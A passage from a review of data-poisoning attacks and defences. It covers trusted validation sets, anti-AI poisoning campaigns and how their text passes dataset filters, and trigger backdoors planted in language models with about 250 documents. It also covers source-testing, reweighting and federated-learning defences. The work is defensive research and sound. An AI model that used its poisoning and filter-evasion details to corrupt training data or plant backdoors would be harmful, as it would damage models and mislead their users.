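Measuring each group's accuracy is also safer than automatically giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Some training methods try to help under-represented groups by increasing the influence of examples that the model fits poorly, but poisoned examples can also be rare and hard to fit. In tests described in *Like Oil and Water* (2025), such methods classified between 98.2% and 100% of the poison as minority-group examples, a higher share than they did of the real minority examples, so they would have amplified the attack.

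### Harm that appears only on disturbed inputs

Measuring accuracy for every group would still miss a model that works on clean inputs but fails on slightly disturbed ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deferred Poisoning* that ordinary poisoning is less threatening than people think, because a gap between training and validation accuracy alerts the defender. They designed their attack to keep validation accuracy normal while making the model fragile. The attacker has access to the whole training set and adds faint changes to the images.

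The attack came closest to this aim on TinyImageNet. ResNet-18 was 72% accurate with or without poison, and two other networks each lost one percentage point. But the poisoned networks were easier to fool. One standard test measures the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. For ResNet-18, poisoning reduced the average change from 0.28% to 0.09% of the size of the image.

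The poison was much easier to detect on the other two datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5 points for two networks and by 14 for the third, from 89% to 75%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it fell by 4 to 7 points. About 40 trusted images would usually reveal the 14-point drop, and about 400 would reveal the 5-point drop for ResNet-18. The paper describes the clean and poisoned accuracies as almost the same, which is reasonable for TinyImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. Stronger versions of the attack lowered accuracy further, to 67% for the network that had started at 89%.

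The fragility extended to random noise, which can occur without an attacker. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images before and after the researchers added Gaussian noise, a common type.

| Network | Clean training data, normal images | Clean training data, noisy images | Poisoned training data, normal images | Poisoned training data, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 80% | 75% | 45% |
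| ResNet-18 | 81% | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 63% | 73% | 37% |

A defender can run the same test by adding noise to copies of the trusted images and keeping their labels. The gap between the clean and poisoned ResNet-18 grows from 5 points on normal images to 19 on noisy ones, so the noisy copies make the attack easier to detect. The defender needs a separate baseline for noisy images, since even a clean network does worse on them. The published noise results cover only CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy already shows the damage. They leave open whether random noise would expose the attack on TinyImageNet, where ordinary accuracy does not reveal it.

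### Whether these attacks refute the claim

In the NIST (2025) taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues made the claim only about availability attacks. They call targeted poisoning, which for them includes subpopulation attacks, "notoriously challenging to defend against". On this reading, attacks that use triggers or target single inputs or small groups fall outside the claim and do not refute it, even though they can do serious harm while accuracy stays high.

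The narrower reading is weak because it makes the claim true almost by definition. A defender does not know which kind of attack to expect, so they cannot conclude from a good validation score that the training data are clean. But a good score limits the number of extra errors on ordinary inputs, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to give up most of the damage or concentrate it on a few inputs.

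The class-oriented attacks are the hardest to reconcile with the narrower reading. Zhao and Lao call theirs per-class availability attacks and recommend periodic accuracy checks as a defence. A check of overall accuracy would expose the attack on trucks, but the defender would probably have to check each class to detect the attack on one ImageNet class. The ImageNet attack is therefore a counterexample to the claim about overall accuracy under Zhao and Lao's definition, though under the NIST definition it is an integrity attack.

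Whether a trusted set can expose deferred poisoning depends on where the noise comes from. If a camera will often produce noisy images, a trusted set of clean ones does not represent the model's real task, and a set that included noisy images would show the harm as a loss of accuracy. If the noise comes from someone trying to fool the model, the attacker is combining poisoning with evasion, and accuracy on ordinary inputs does not measure resistance to evasion.

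## Language models and attempts to make them worse

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has no single test accuracy, because it writes text instead of choosing a label and most prompts have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore need other measures to check it for broad damage. They also have much less control over the training data. They first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of words, mostly from web pages that strangers wrote. They then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

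### Loss on trusted text

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text is the average over all tokens of

−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is 2.08, the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among eight tokens. This number of tokens, e raised to the power of the loss, is called the perplexity.

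A developer can measure the loss on trusted text that the model has never seen. If poison lowers the probability the model gives each correct token by 5%, the loss rises by 0.05. The loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of perhaps 3, but averaging over ten million tokens would give a standard error of about 0.001. The real figure is higher because tokens in the same document are not independent. Chance is still much less of a problem than with 2,000 test images.

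Damage confined to a few tokens barely changes a language model's average loss. Suppose a fact about one drug comes up once in every million tokens, and poisoning cuts the probability of the correct word from 50% to 5%. The loss on that word rises by 2.3, but the average rises by only 0.0000023. The average also gives every token equal weight, although some matter far more than others. One wrong symbol can break a program in which every other token is easy to predict.

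Suitable text for a trusted validation set is hard to find. Old public text is probably in the training data already, so the model may have memorised it. New public text may come from the people trying to poison the model. Text that the developer commissions or licenses privately avoids both problems, but may not resemble what users write.

### Benchmark scores and leaked answers

Developers also test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Programming benchmarks usually run the code that the model writes, so they can detect broken logic that barely affects the loss. Broad damage should also lower many scores at once. If two models were equally good and the developer chose in advance which one to suspect, that model would do worse on at least 16 of 20 independent benchmarks only about 0.6%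 of the time. Real benchmarks overlap in what they test, so such a result would be weaker evidence than this figure suggests. Benchmarks also miss damage to abilities they don't test.

Another weakness is that people post benchmark questions and answers online, where crawlers collect them for training, and the model can then memorise the answers. Suppose a reference model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Before the developer trains the next model, 30% of the answers leak into the training data. The new model is poisoned and can answer only 60% of unfamiliar questions, but it has memorised all the leaked ones. Its score is

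0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

The developer sees a two-point gain, although the model's real ability has fallen by ten points. Memorisation is rarely this complete when a benchmark appears only a few times in a huge training set. The developer can avoid the problem by testing the model on questions written after the training data was collected.

### The campaigns of 2026

Some opponents of AI publish corrupted text, hoping that future models will train on it. The best-documented project is Poison Fountain, a web service that generates faulty text and code for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Its organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Futurism reported in January 2026. Website owners who support the project set up their servers to send the service's pages to AI companies'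 crawlers.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand and found at least one error in 68%. Some of the code called nonexistent functions, and one sports report named a nonexistent baseball team. They found no errors in the rest, which a model could presumably learn from without harm.

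Developers filter web data before training on it, but many filters check a document's form and not whether its content is true. When Zhang and colleagues ran the project's faulty code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a dataset and model for programming, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters are designed for files from public code repositories, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to one first, which a separate tool already does automatically.

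Zhang and colleagues classify Poison Fountain as an integrity attack. But its organisers want to make models worse in general, which the poisoning literature would usually call an attempted availability attack. Zhang and colleagues reserve "availability" for crawler tarpits, which waste crawlers' time by trapping them in endless generated pages. Tarpit text can also end up in training data. Only 16.4% of it passed the filters at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%.

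Another campaign is based in the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI. An anonymous moderator set it up in January, and it had 34,000 members by August, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026). AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports 46,000 members for what appears to be the same group. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the group's false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

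That success came through retrieval, not training. The search engine had retrieved the group's posts and a fake news site, and its model summarised them. A security specialist cited by Exame points out that the model may have been working correctly with false information. A developer who tested the model on trusted text would find nothing wrong with it, because its parameters had not changed.

### How much of a training set the campaigns could reach

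Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three poisoning and tarpit sites in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset made from that archive. If all 564 documents passed the filters and each contained 1,500 tokens, they would make up about 0.0003% of a 260-billion-token dataset, a small training set by current standards. Reaching 1% would take about 1.7 million such documents, roughly 3,000 times as many, and a larger training set would take proportionally more. These counts cover only the sites that Zhang and colleagues could identify in one public archive. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect.

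Attackers could poison many more pages by posting comments on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that trying to post a poisoned comment on a random Common Crawl page would get it into a filtered training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and they acknowledge that some sites may block automated comments in ways their method could not detect.

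Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of filtered documents. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, an attacker who commented on every possible page could reach about 2.4% of the filtered documents (3.4% × 71.9%). The comments averaged 37.5 words, so on pages of 500 words they would make up less than 0.2% of the dataset's text, even if website owners deleted none of them.

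Filtering can also remove the most destructive poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change the opinions it expresses.

No one appears to have published evidence that any of these campaigns has made a model worse. Zhang and colleagues studied the text and how it gets into datasets, but they list no results from models trained on it. A measurable general effect seems unlikely at the present scale. In Lu and colleagues' gradient-cancelling experiments, even 3% carefully optimised poison lowered neural networks' accuracy by only 6–14 points, and Poison Fountain's errors probably partly cancel out, as random label flips do. If a campaign did damage a model broadly, it should raise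 the loss on trusted text or lower many benchmark scores, and the detection argument is strongest in that case.

### Two hundred and fifty documents and a trigger

A small number of documents can still have a strong effect if they all teach the model the same unusual behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400–900 random tokens.

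The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, none of the attacks succeeded. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, and attacks with 500 also succeeded. They trained each combination of model, dataset size and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

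The table shows how small a share of the training data the 250 documents were. They contained about 420,000 tokens in total.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Little or no clean text contains the trigger phrase, so adding more clean text does not teach the model a different response to it. In availability attacks, by contrast, clean examples usually counteract the poisoned ones.

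Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, because a prompt that contains the trigger gets no useful answer. It is also a backdoor, so ordinary tests miss it unless they contain the trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that models poisoned with an earlier version of the attack, which used 0.1% of the training data, behaved indistinguishably from clean ones when the trigger was absent. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor during fine-tuning, the model's scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of a model fine-tuned without poison.

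An attacker could choose a phrase that people actually use, such as a product's name, to deny them answers about it. Such an attack would harm more users but be easier to detect. If the phrase appeared in one of every 20 trusted prompts, for example, the share of good answers could fall by five percentage points. Common phrases may also be harder to poison, because the clean data would contain many normal uses of them.

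The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour produced by their pretraining attacks would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

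### Medical misinformation with unchanged benchmark scores

Poison can also cause harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They targeted some medical concepts and kept others as controls. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

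The scores may be unchanged because few benchmark questions concern the attacked concepts. If 20 of 1,000 questions did, a five-point fall in accuracy on those 20 would lower the overall score by only 0.1 points.

A test aimed at the right subject works much better. Alber and colleagues checked models' medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. But it requires knowing in advance that medicine is a likely target and having a reliable medical database. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues used harmless-looking fine-tuning examples to plant social biases in language models while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

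### The missing baseline and the cost of a late discovery

Even broad damage is hard to recognise without a clean model for comparison. Researchers can train one alongside the poisoned model, as Graf and colleagues did for each of their five model sizes, but a company that uses most of its computing power on one large pretraining run cannot. The company's previous model is a poor baseline because the new model is usually larger and trained on more data, so the new model's scores may rise despite the poison.

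Developers can train small models to predict how well a large one should do. But if the small models learn from the same poisoned corpus, the prediction already includes some of the damage. To test a suspicious source, such as web pages from the past year, a developer needs to train one small model with it and one without it, then compare their losses on trusted text.

Such trials take little compute compared with the full run. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a trial with a tenth of each takes about a hundredth of the compute. Two such trials with 1.3 billion parameters would add about 2% to the compute for a 13-billion-parameter run. A developer can also continue training from a saved copy of a larger model. Souly and colleagues did this with a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model because full pretraining runs were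 too expensive.

Small trials reveal broad damage better than they reveal backdoors. A random tenth of the corpus contains the same share of poison as the whole, but only a tenth as many poisoned documents. If the full corpus contained 250 documents with a trigger, the trial would contain about 25, well below the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that planted opinions can also look weaker in small trials. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the share of test cases in which the model preferred the favoured company rose by 3.0 percentage points for a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 for one with 1.3 billion. The larger model had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens, because its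 training set was 20 times as large. After fine-tuning on clean data, the increases fell to 1.8 and 2.3 points.

Checks during the full run can limit how much training is wasted if poisoned data gets in. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and can measure each one's loss on trusted text. If the loss jumps soon after training reaches a new batch of data, they can go back to the last good checkpoint and leave that batch out. If they check after every 1% of the run and catch the jump at the next check, they lose about 1% of the work. But developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poison evenly through the run. The loss then falls a little too slowly from the start, with no jump, so developers again need a baseline to notice.

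*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that most of the attacks it covers target conversations, so their success is hard to measure until the model is fine-tuned for conversation after pretraining. Graf and colleagues warn that if a developer discovers the damage only at that stage, fixing it may require retraining the model from scratch.

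## Finding the cause of a drop and repairing the model

Suppose a spam filter's accuracy on 2,000 trusted messages falls from 95% to 86% after a routine retraining. A drop that large on that many messages can't be due to chance. But poisoned data is only one of several possible causes, and the defender needs to find the cause before choosing a repair.

Developers may also be short of time. Late detection is a drawback, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. A developer who finds the drop in testing has already paid for the training run. If the filter is already in use and handles a million messages a day, it makes 90,000 extra mistakes each day of the investigation.

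### Causes other than poison

Two checks rule out many causes other than poisoning. The defender first scores last month's filter on current trusted mail. If it also does badly, the mail has probably changed. They then use the current software to train a filter on last month's training data and score it on last month's trusted mail. If this filter does worse than last month's did, a change in the software probably caused the drop. For example, an update may have dropped a feature or mixed up some labels.

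| Cause of the drop | Previous filter, current mail | Current software, last month's data and mail | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail has changed | Low | Normal | Errors mostly on new kinds of message |
| Fault in the training software | Normal | Low | Drop begins with a software update |
| Honest labelling mistakes | Normal | Normal | Wrong labels come from many users, mostly on ambiguous messages |
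| Poison | Normal | Normal | Wrong labels come from a few accounts, or messages are ones no ordinary user would send |

Neither check separates honest mistakes from poison, because both are faults in the new training data. To tell them apart, the defender needs to know who supplied the data. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails, which record each user's activity and the data they handled, so that the defender can find malicious users after an attack and exclude them. Even a good record may not show whether the faults were deliberate. If a redesigned email program puts the "report spam" button where "archive" used to be, thousands of users may start mislabelling newsletters on the same day. A careful attacker may also spread false reports over many accounts to make them look like ordinary mistakes.

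Removing the bad data repairs the filter in either case. But an attacker may send more, so the defender also has to block the accounts or change how the filter collects its labels.

A drop in a language model's accuracy may also come from model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety that repeated training on model-written text can cause. Web pages increasingly contain such text. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write. If a model reproduces this rate exactly and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of its sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, so the next model can't learn it. Common phrases hardly ever disappear this way, so the damage begins with rare ones.

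*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists signs of collapse that a developer can monitor. The most common tokens become more probable, the text contains fewer distinct word sequences, and performance on rare subjects falls early. Xie and Hu distinguish collapse from poisoning, in which an attacker designs the data. The signs are only indirect evidence of which one occurred, since an attacker could also produce them by flooding the web with repetitive machine-written text.

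### Leaving out one source at a time

Once the new training data is the likely cause of the drop, a trusted set can help the defender find the bad part. Suppose ten firms supply the training mail. Nine each supply 50 newsletters correctly labeled "legitimate", and the tenth supplies 500 labeled "spam". For simplicity, suppose the filter gives every newsletter the label that is more common among the training newsletters. It then treats them all as spam, because 500 have that label and only 450 are labeled "legitimate". Newsletters make up 10% of real mail, as in the earlier example, so accuracy falls from 95% to 86%.

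The defender retrains the filter ten times, leaving out a different firm's data each time, and scores each version on the trusted set. Accuracy returns to 95% when the dishonest firm's data is left out, and doesn't change when any other firm's is.

Leaving out one firm at a time fails as a test if two firms each supply 500 mislabelled newsletters, because when the defender leaves out one of these firms, the other still outweighs the eight honest firms.

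| Firms left out | One dishonest firm: newsletters marked spam / legitimate | Accuracy | Two dishonest firms: newsletters marked spam / legitimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 / 450 | 86% | 1,000 / 400 | 86% |
| One honest firm | 500 / 400 | 86% | 1,000 / 350 | 86% |
| One dishonest firm | 0 / 450 | 95% | 500 / 400 | 86% |
| Both dishonest firms | – | – | 0 / 400 | 95% |

All ten retrained filters score 86%, so the defender might wrongly conclude that no firm is to blame. Leaving out each possible pair of firms in turn would reveal the two dishonest ones, but it takes 45 more training runs. If there were a third dishonest firm, the defender would need up to 120 more runs after that. The accuracy of real filters changes less abruptly, so leaving out one of two bad sources may recover some of it. Leaving out a good source usually lowers accuracy slightly, because the filter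 has less data to learn from.

The defender can avoid this kind of masking by starting with trusted data and adding one firm at a time. If they set aside fewer than 500 trusted newsletters for training, either dishonest firm will lower accuracy on its own. Training a separate model on each source works similarly, and in *Beyond Full Poisoning* this method identified the source of perturbed images every time. Both methods need enough data from each source to train a usable model.

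Adding sources one by one has the opposite weakness: it misses sources that do harm only together. Suppose the trusted training data contain 400 correctly labelled newsletters and two firms each add 300 with the wrong label. Adding either firm's data alone leaves the correct label in the majority, but adding both puts it in the minority. Leaving out one firm at a time works well here, because removing either one restores accuracy. A defender who can do about 20 training runs should therefore use both tests.

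### Testing individual examples with RONI

Nelson and colleagues applied the same idea to single messages in 2008, to defend SpamBayes against their own dictionary attack. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), decides whether a new message should enter the training set:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
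3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the five results.
5. Reject the new message if it does significant harm on average.

RONI was tested on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Adding an attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in each validation sample. Adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between the two figures would catch every attack message without rejecting ordinary spam. But RONI did not detect the focused attack, which targets one future email and may have no visible effect on the messages already in the pool.

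This experiment drew its validation messages from the pool of training mail, so they were not a trusted set. If 1% of that pool were already poisoned, a draw of 70 messages would include at least one poisoned message about half the time.

RONI worked because a dictionary attack message is enormous and the training sample was tiny. In the full-sized experiment, 101 attack messages lowered accuracy by at most 18 points, an average of less than 0.2 points per message, which is well below the sampling error of a test with 2,000 messages.

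In neural networks, one example has an even smaller effect. Lu and colleagues' Stackelberg attack used 1,500 poisoned images to lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, an average of 0.0037 points per image. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is about a third of one correct answer. In Jordan's experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs on identical data. With that much variation, a defender would need about 20,000 training runs with a poisoned image and another 20,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect.

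Masking is also worse when examples are tested individually. In the newsletter case with one dishonest firm, 500 wrong labels outweigh 450 correct ones. Removing any single newsletter doesn't change the filter's behaviour, so RONI would classify all 500 as harmless. Testing groups of examples that share a supplier, an account or a date is usually more practical.

### Finding the labels that conflict with trusted examples

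Another approach is to ask which changes to the training labels would make the model agree with the trusted examples. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, turned this into a method called DUTI. It looks for new labels that minimise

loss on the trusted examples + loss on the relabelled training data + γ × share of labels changed

where the model in question is the one that training on the new labels would produce. The first term favours labels that make the model right about the trusted examples. The second favours labels that are consistent with one another. The third discourages unnecessary changes, and γ determines how strongly.

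This is a two-level problem like the attacker's, since the defender has to predict how each change would affect the trained model. DUTI makes the search easier by allowing a label to change partway, such as to 70% "spam" and 30% "legitimate". It starts with γ so high that almost no labels change, then repeatedly halves it so that more do. An expert checks the labels that changed first, since these are the most likely to be wrong.

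In one test, 133 of the 400 digit images in the training set had wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues produced the errors by having a neural network classify heavily blurred copies, to imitate a person with poor eyesight. With 160 trusted images, DUTI proposed the right digit for more than half of the wrong labels in fewer than 200 attempts. Someone who checked 200 of the 400 images at random would also find about half of the errors, but DUTI proposed the correct digit as well. It also did better than two simpler methods, especially among the first images it flagged.

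In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 points along a wave and turned one of its peaks upside down, which made 24 points wrong. They supplied three trusted points, all near one side of that peak. The simpler methods flagged only the wrong points near the trusted ones, but DUTI flagged points across the whole peak. An attacker's errors may also follow a consistent pattern, and DUTI can find that pattern from a few trusted examples, but only if they include cases that the model gets wrong.

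DUTI can also flag correct labels. Zhang and colleagues describe three situations in which a model misclassifies trusted examples even though its training labels are correct. The model may be too simple for the task, the training data may contain few examples like the trusted ones, or the model may have overfitted data in which the classes naturally overlap. DUTI still proposes label changes in all three situations. If an expert checks the proposed changes and finds that the original labels were right, that is evidence for one of these causes and against label flipping.

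The tested version of DUTI handles only a few thousand training examples, changes only labels, and requires a convex training problem, which excludes deep networks. It would help little against a clean-label attack, where the labels are already correct.

### Giving less weight to suspicious sources

*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) weights each source by how well its data fit a small trusted set, so a defender does not have to classify sources as good or bad. It measures the fit by the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between any model's average loss on the source and its average loss on the trusted data. To estimate the discrepancy, it searches for a model that does well on one of the two datasets and badly on the other.

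For example, a filter that correctly treats newsletters as legitimate may misclassify 5% of trusted mail. On a source that marks all newsletters as spam, the same filter disagrees with 14% of the labels, so the discrepancy is at least 9 points. For an honest source, the true discrepancy would be close to zero, although chance makes the estimate larger when the trusted set is small. Each source is compared with the trusted data separately, so two bad sources cannot mask each other.

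With α<sub>i</sub> for the weight of source *i*, *d*<sub>i</sub> for its discrepancy and *m*<sub>i</sub> for its number of examples, the method chooses weights that add up to one and minimise

Σ α<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> + λ√(Σ α<sub>i</sub>²/*m*<sub>i</sub>)

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours using as much data as possible, because a model trained on few examples is less reliable. If λ is very large, every example gets the same weight, as in ordinary training. If λ is zero and the trusted set is one of the sources, all the weight goes to the trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted data.

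They first tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product, the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, given 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The average error was 28.9% with the weighting, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with all the reviews weighted equally. The gain over using only trusted reviews was small, and the other reviews were less relevant but had not been attacked.

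In a second test, closer to an attack, Konstantinov and Lampert divided photographs of animals into a trusted set of 500 images and 59 other sources of 500 each, then corrupted some of the sources, for instance by shuffling their labels or blurring their images. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighted model did clearly better than a model trained on all the data in 468 of the 510 combinations of task and type of corruption. It did clearly better than a model trained only on the trusted data in 442. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as the model trained only on the trusted data. Methods that take the median of models trained on each source worked reasonably well until about half the sources were corrupted.

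None of these corruptions was designed to get past the weighting. An attacker could try to keep the discrepancy low by supplying mostly good data, but that would also limit the harm. Konstantinov and Lampert prove an upper bound on the extra loss, and the bound shrinks as the weighted discrepancies shrink. It applies to average loss, so a source could still ruin the model's predictions on a small group of inputs.

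### Updates from many participants

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, they train the current model on their own data and send the changes, called updates, to a central server, which averages them. A participant can poison its training data, or it can send an arbitrary update, which is called model poisoning. The server cannot inspect the data, but it can test how each update changes the model's performance on a small trusted set.

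Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested a validation-based defense against their own attacks. The server calculates the shared model with and without each update, measures the difference on 100 validation examples and discards the most harmful updates. It discards as many updates as the maximum number of malicious participants, so that number must be known. One version measures the error rate, another measures the loss, and a third discards every update that either of the first two would discard.

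The tests used logistic regression on MNIST, with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The server combined the remaining updates by one of three rules meant to resist extreme values. Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter. The table gives error rates under an attack designed for Krum (first row) and one designed for the trimmed mean (the other two rows).

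| Rule | No attack | Attack | Attack, rejection by error rate | Attack, rejection by loss | Attack, rejection by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejecting updates by loss completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean and the median. Rejecting them by error rate hardly helped the trimmed mean and made the median worse, because the server discarded honest updates. Loss probably worked better because one update in 100 always changes it a little but rarely changes the predicted label of any of the 100 validation examples. Neither version protected Krum, probably because of masking. If several malicious updates are nearly identical and the server leaves out one, Krum can pick another.

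*FLTrust* (2020) describes a method that avoids comparing models with and without each update. The server keeps about 100 trusted examples and calculates its own update from them in every round. It then gives each participant's update a trust score, the cosine of the angle between that update and its own. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server replaces negative scores with zero, rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them using the scores as weights.

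In an example with two parameters, the server's update is (1, 0), two honest participants send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker sends (−10, 0). The plain average of the three participants' updates is (−2.8, 0), which moves the model the wrong way. Each honest update has a trust score of 0.8 and the attacker's has a score of 0, so the average weighted by trust score is (0.8, 0).

The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, again with 20 malicious participants out of 100. Fang and colleagues designed the "trim attack" against the trimmed mean and median. The adaptive attacker targets FLTrust and knows everything about the system, including the server's own update.

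| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 25% | 18% |
| Label flipping | 21% | 45% | 18% |
| Trim attack | 81% | 75% | 20% |
| Adaptive attack | 90% | 82% | 20% |

There were too few trusted examples to train a good model. On MNIST, a model trained on them alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without an attack. But they were enough for the server to estimate roughly which direction an honest participant's update should take. FLTrust becomes less reliable if the trusted examples differ too much from the participants' data, because honest participants' updates may then point away from the server's.

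Later attacks have done more damage to FLTrust. *XFED* (2026) lists two tests in which seven attacks, most of them newer than FLTrust, lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 9 percentage points. Some of these attacks lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by more than 80 points, so FLTrust still prevented most of the harm. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can get around such defences by designing updates that pass the server's test.

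### Going back, retraining and trimming

The quickest repair is to return to an earlier model. This restores the service immediately but loses whatever the newer model had learned about recent mail. The defender should choose the earlier model by its accuracy on trusted data, because training error may not reveal an attack. Fang and colleagues considered a rule that goes back a few rounds whenever the training error rises unusually, but their attacks never triggered it because the training error kept falling normally even as they damaged the model.

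For a lasting repair, the defender usually has to remove the poison and train again. Removing only part of it may not help. In the example with two dishonest firms, 1,000 newsletters have the wrong label and 400 have the right one. A defender who deletes half of the wrong ones still has 500 wrong labels and 400 right ones, and the retrained filter is as bad as before. Accuracy recovers only once they delete more than 600. So the deleted data may have been harmful even if accuracy doesn't improve after partial cleaning.

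Trimmed-loss training combines cleaning and training. Jagielski and colleagues proposed one such method, TRIM, in their 2018 study of regression. As Fang and colleagues describe it, TRIM searches for a model and a training subset of a given size that minimize the model's loss on that subset. It treats the examples outside the subset as poison.

In the earlier regression example, adding one poisoned value of 1,010 to 100 clean ones raised the prediction from 0 to 10. The poisoned value has by far the largest loss, so keeping only the 100 values with the smallest losses removes it and returns the prediction to 0.

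This method needs no trusted data, but it assumes that clean examples fit together better than poisoned ones. That assumption fails for the newsletters, because a model that treats them as spam fits the 1,000 wrong labels well and the 400 correct ones badly. Trimming would therefore discard the correct ones and strengthen the attack. The defender also has to choose how many examples to discard, since discarding too few leaves poison in the data and discarding too many removes unusual but genuine cases. A trusted set can help with both problems, because the defender can use it to compare the accuracy of models trained with different amounts of trimming.

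### Removing poison from a trained model

Retraining a large model may cost too much. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, to let people withdraw their data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) also presents it as a way to remove the effects of poisoning and make the model useful again.

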